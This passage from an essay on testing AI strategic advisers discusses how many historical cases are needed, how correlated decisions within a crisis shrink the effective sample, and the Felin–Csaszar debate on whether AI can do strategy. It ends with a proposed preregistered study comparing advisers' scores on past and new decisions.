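The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent standards. The test therefore needs about 200 cases, and an adviser has to get at least 115 of them right to pass. A coin-flipper would pass about 2 percent of the time, and an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time would pass about 79 percent of the time.

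With only 30 cases, an adviser has to be right at least 21 times, and a 60 percent adviser would manage this only about 18 percent of the time. The number needed depends heavily on how good the adviser is:

| Adviser's true success rate | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 200 |
| 70% | About 50 |

The tester can tell from the historical record whether advice was right when the leader took the recommended option. If an adviser recommends an untried option in 30 percent of decisions, the tester can't score those recommendations and needs either many more decisions or a different measure, such as the accuracy of the adviser's forecasts about the option the leader chose.

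Comparing two good advisers is even harder. Metaculus used 297 questions in its spring bot tournament, and that wasn't enough to reliably tell any of the top ten apart.

### Cases that share a cause

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but decisions from the same crisis are not. Suppose a tester uses Kennedy's choices on 16, 20 and 27 October 1962 as three cases. A model will probably do well on all three if it assumes Khrushchev is looking for a way out, and badly on all three if it assumes he wants a war, so the tester learns little more from three scores than from one.

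Statisticians estimate how many independent cases such a set is worth with this formula:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of decisions, m is the number from each crisis and ρ is the correlation between results within a crisis. Suppose a tester has 200 decisions, ten from each of 20 crises, and the correlation is 0.3. Those decisions are equivalent to 200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54, independent decisions. To get the equivalent of 200 independent decisions, the tester would need 740 decisions, ten from each of 74 crises.

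The outcomes of crises from the same era can share a cause. If Soviet leaders usually avoided direct war with the United States, an adviser that always recommends standing firm could score well on Cold War crises. Testing it on another 50 of them would make its score look more certain, but wouldn't show whether standing firm works against other opponents.

Paleka and colleagues show how an adviser can win such a test by gambling. They imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American policy in 2025, most of which depend on who wins the presidential election. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the election settles every answer and each candidate has an even chance. An honest forecaster says 50 percent each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler picks a winner and gives 90 percent to every outcome that would follow from that candidate's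 victory. The gambler scores 0.01 if the guess is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.41.

The gambler is the worse forecaster but beats the honest one half the time. If several gamblers enter and back different candidates, one of them is certain to come first. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that no single event decides all the results. Someone testing strategic advice could likewise require an adviser to do well in several eras and regions.

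A single event can change how good a whole group of experts appears. Tetlock and colleagues rescored a set of old forecasts, unchanged, as if history had gone differently. The experts' advantage over generalists would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

### Felin and Csaszar on whether AI can do strategy

Some scholars think no amount of testing on past decisions would be enough, because strategy is about doing something new. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, is a debate on this published in *Strategy Science* in March 2026. In it, Felin argues that AI cannot do strategy, because models trained on past text repeat its dominant beliefs. He imagines a language model trained on all the scientific writing available in 1633, when Galileo was defending the idea that the Earth moves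 around the Sun. Felin thinks the model would contradict Galileo's theory because most of its training texts did.

Felin presents the vintage model Ranke-4B as a real version of this thought experiment and says that it can only summarise how people of its time talked about the future. But Ranke-4B is very small, and he reports no experiment that separates the effect of training on old text from the effect of size.

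His more substantial evidence is a study by Bonelli of venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools. They became better at picking companies that resembled earlier successes but less likely to back the unusual ones that became very large. An adviser with the same tendency could score well on ordinary disputes and still give bad advice on an unprecedented one. But the study covers tools that predict from past data, and a language model that can reason about an unfamiliar plan may not have the same weakness.

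Csaszar replies that people also learn only from the past. He expects AI to find new strategies by searching through far more options than a person could, much as chess programs combine a rough judgment of each position with a search through billions of moves. But in strategy, AI lacks a clear signal of success like checkmate in chess. He therefore wants researchers to make strategy verifiable with three kinds of test: forecasts of results such as product launches, expert comparisons of AI and human plans, and tests of abilities such as causal reasoning.

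Two other contributors take positions between them. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman thinks past data may be enough to train AI for routine decisions such as marketing campaigns, but she doubts anyone knows what the right answers would look like for larger ones. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School argues that the fair comparison is with human experts, who make many mistakes. In one study by his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about 49 percent of cavities.

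### What new mathematics says about Felin's premise

Mathematical results from 2026 contradict Felin's general claim that a model can't go beyond the beliefs in its training data. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two standard assumptions in computer science, one about how fast a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero and the other about how fast it can find the shortest routes between all points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Much of the literature the model could have learned from treated both assumptions as true, so a model that only repeated the dominant view would have accepted them.

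In another success, the best of five AI systems tested in First Proof (2026) solved nine of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. De Neufville had doubted that language models could produce new insights, but dropped this objection after the models began solving important open problems.

A narrower version of Felin's argument holds for strategies that no government has ever used. If a model proposed one, nobody could confirm beforehand that it would work, and there would be few past cases to compare it with. In mathematics, a model can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works, because mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for events and a failed attempt does little harm. Kennedy couldn't test responses to the missiles in Cuba this way.

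Felin and Csaszar agree more on this point than their answers suggest, since both think AI can't learn strategy without a way to check it. Of Csaszar's three kinds of test, forecasts come closest to a proof checker, but they can only check the option somebody chose. Expert ratings and simulated worlds can cover the other options, though less reliably.

### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could measure directly whether success on past decisions predicts success on new ones. No published study appears to have done this for strategic advice. It would take six steps:

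1. Choose a varied group of AI advisers, preferably built on models that anyone can download, and freeze them.
2. Score every adviser on at least 200 past decisions from many separate disputes. Include some from after the models' training data end, and report these separately.
3. Preregister the rest of the study, which means publishing the rules for choosing new cases, the questions, the scoring and the analysis before the first new case arises.
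4. For the next two years, give every adviser a brief on each new decision that fits the rules, and store the advice before the government chooses.
5. Score the new advice in the same way as the old, using forecasts about the chosen option, claims about facts that later come out, and grades from people who don't yet know the result.
6. Report the correlation between the advisers' old and new scores.

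A high correlation between scores on past and new decisions would mean that a ministry could use past decisions to choose an adviser. If only the scores on past decisions made after the training data ended predicted the new scores, memorization would be the likely reason that scores on earlier decisions did not. The researchers should also check whether the old scores predict the new ones better than a general test of ability does, because otherwise the historical cases add nothing to the prediction.

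The correlation between advisers' scores on past and new decisions will understate how well their skill persists, because luck affects both scores. Suppose the advisers' true success rates average 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and stay the same for past and new cases. With 200 independent past cases and 50 new ones, the expected correlation is still only about 0.48. A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 would therefore be hard to interpret, and the researchers should publish the correlation they would expect if skill persisted perfectly alongside the one they find.

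The study also needs enough advisers. With 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study would detect even perfect persistence only a little more than half the time. A study with 60 would almost always detect it. ForecastBench has tested more than 500 entrants, so finding 60 is realistic, but they would need to use many different underlying models. Sixty advisers built on the same three models would tend to make the same mistakes, so testing them would provide little more information than testing three.
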